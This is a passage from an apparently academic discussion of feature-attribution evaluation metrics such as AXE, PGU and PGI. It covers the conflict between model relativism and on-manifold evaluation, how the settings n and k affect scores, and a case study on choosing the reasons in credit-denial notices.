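AXE can score a column that the model never uses above one that it does. Suppose a model adds an applicant's salary and bonus and approves anyone whose total is high enough. The table also has a column for total income, which the model ignores. Applicants with similar total incomes nearly always get the same decision, but applicants with similar salaries may not, because their bonuses may be very different. With $n = 1$, AXE therefore scores "total income" above "salary". This ranking satisfies the requirement, because a model that used the total directly would make the same decisions, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which columns the model uses.

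AXE and PGU differ in much the same way as conditional and marginal filling-in. Both metrics keep the important features fixed, or nearly so, and check whether the prediction stays the same when the other features vary. PGU varies the other features with random noise, whereas AXE uses the values they take among real people who match on the important features. The average prediction of AXE's neighbours is close to cohort Shapley's $v(S)$.

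The argument against PGI therefore also applies to AXE. An explanation method could search for the features whose neighbours best recover each prediction, which would guarantee it the best possible AXE score. Every metric favours some method this way, so a defence of AXE has to explain why real cases are the right ones to compare. Rawal and colleagues cite user studies in which good explanations helped people predict what a model would do. That is a good reason to compare real cases if people will only meet realistic ones, but AXE uses a nearest-neighbour calculation in place of a person, and they didn't test whether people predict better with explanations that score higher on AXE.

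### Do the principles conflict?

The 2025 versions of model relativism and on-manifold evaluation are compatible. Model relativism requires only that changing the model sometimes changes which explanation a metric ranks best. AXE meets this requirement because its scores depend on the model's predictions for real cases.

In January 2026, Rawal and colleagues applied the principles to Rashomon sets and made model relativism more demanding. Under their version, a metric should favour correspondingly different explanations when two models make similar predictions by different internal mechanisms, and the same explanations when the models share a mechanism and differ only off the manifold.

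The lender's models $f$ and $g$ show that the new version can conflict with on-manifold evaluation. The two models use different columns, so they have different mechanisms in the ordinary sense of the word, and model relativism calls for different explanations. But on-manifold evaluation gives every explanation the same score under $f$ as under $g$, so any explanation that scores best for one model also scores best for the other.

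Rawal and colleagues try to reconcile the principles using the example of models built to hide discrimination. A biased model and its disguised version both use the protected feature on realistic inputs, so they have the same mechanism there and should get the same explanation. This argument works because the researchers wrote the models and know which features each one uses. AXE uses only the predictions, which aren't enough to determine whether two models share a mechanism.

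One way to resolve the conflict is to define a mechanism by what a model predicts on realistic inputs, which gives $f$ and $g$ the same mechanism. Model relativism would then no longer apply to models that agree on all the data, but it would still apply to most pairs in a Rashomon set. Rawal and colleagues, for example, compare models with coefficients (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3), which make similar predictions but may disagree about some real cases. To separate $f$ from $g$, a metric has to give up on-manifold evaluation and either query the models off the data or inspect their code.

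### Sign, size and the choice of settings

AXE uses an explanation only to select features, so most of what the explanation contains doesn't affect the score. With $n = 1$, the attributions (5, 1), (−5, 1) and (5, −4.9) all get the same score. In the diabetes example, the patient's body mass index lowered the predicted risk according to SHAP but raised it according to LIME and Integrated Gradients. SHAP's perfect AXE score doesn't show which was right.

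The choice of $n$ matters most when features interact. In the four-cluster data, suppose a model returns 1 when $X_1$ and $X_2$ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Neighbours on either feature alone are split evenly between the two predictions, so with $n = 1$ each feature scores about 0.5, no better than an irrelevant third column. With $n = 2$, an explanation that ranks $X_1$ and $X_2$ highest scores about 1. Combining the results for every $n$ helps, but when $n$ equals the total number of features, all explanations get the same score because every column is included.

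The number of neighbours, $k$, matters more in small datasets than in the four clusters. A small $k$ makes each prediction depend on a few people, while a large $k$ includes people who aren't similar. When $n$ is more than 1, the choice of neighbours also depends on the columns' units, as projected gradients do.

### Choosing a metric for a purpose

Shanklin and colleagues think researchers should expect metrics to disagree, because "faithful to the model" doesn't specify exactly what an explanation claims. They describe a metric by three choices: which inputs to compare with the explained one, which outputs count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrote eight metrics in this form, including PGI and PGU, and argue that a user must justify the choices by the explanation's purpose.

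Their case study is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons in these notices with a Shapley calculation that replaces groups of the applicant's features with those of an approved reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues find good grounds for using a reference close to the approval threshold, since the notice should tell applicants where they fell short. They find no equally clear grounds for dividing joint effects the way Shapley values do.

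Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 to each of the two interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But if the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, correcting that entry would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors would.

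A metric that scores a notice by how well it directs applicants to such errors has to account for what happens when one entry changes and the rest stay the same. AXE can reflect this only if the data include similar people with lower credit use. If they don't, the corrected record is off the manifold, and the lender has to run the model on it to find out what the correction would do.
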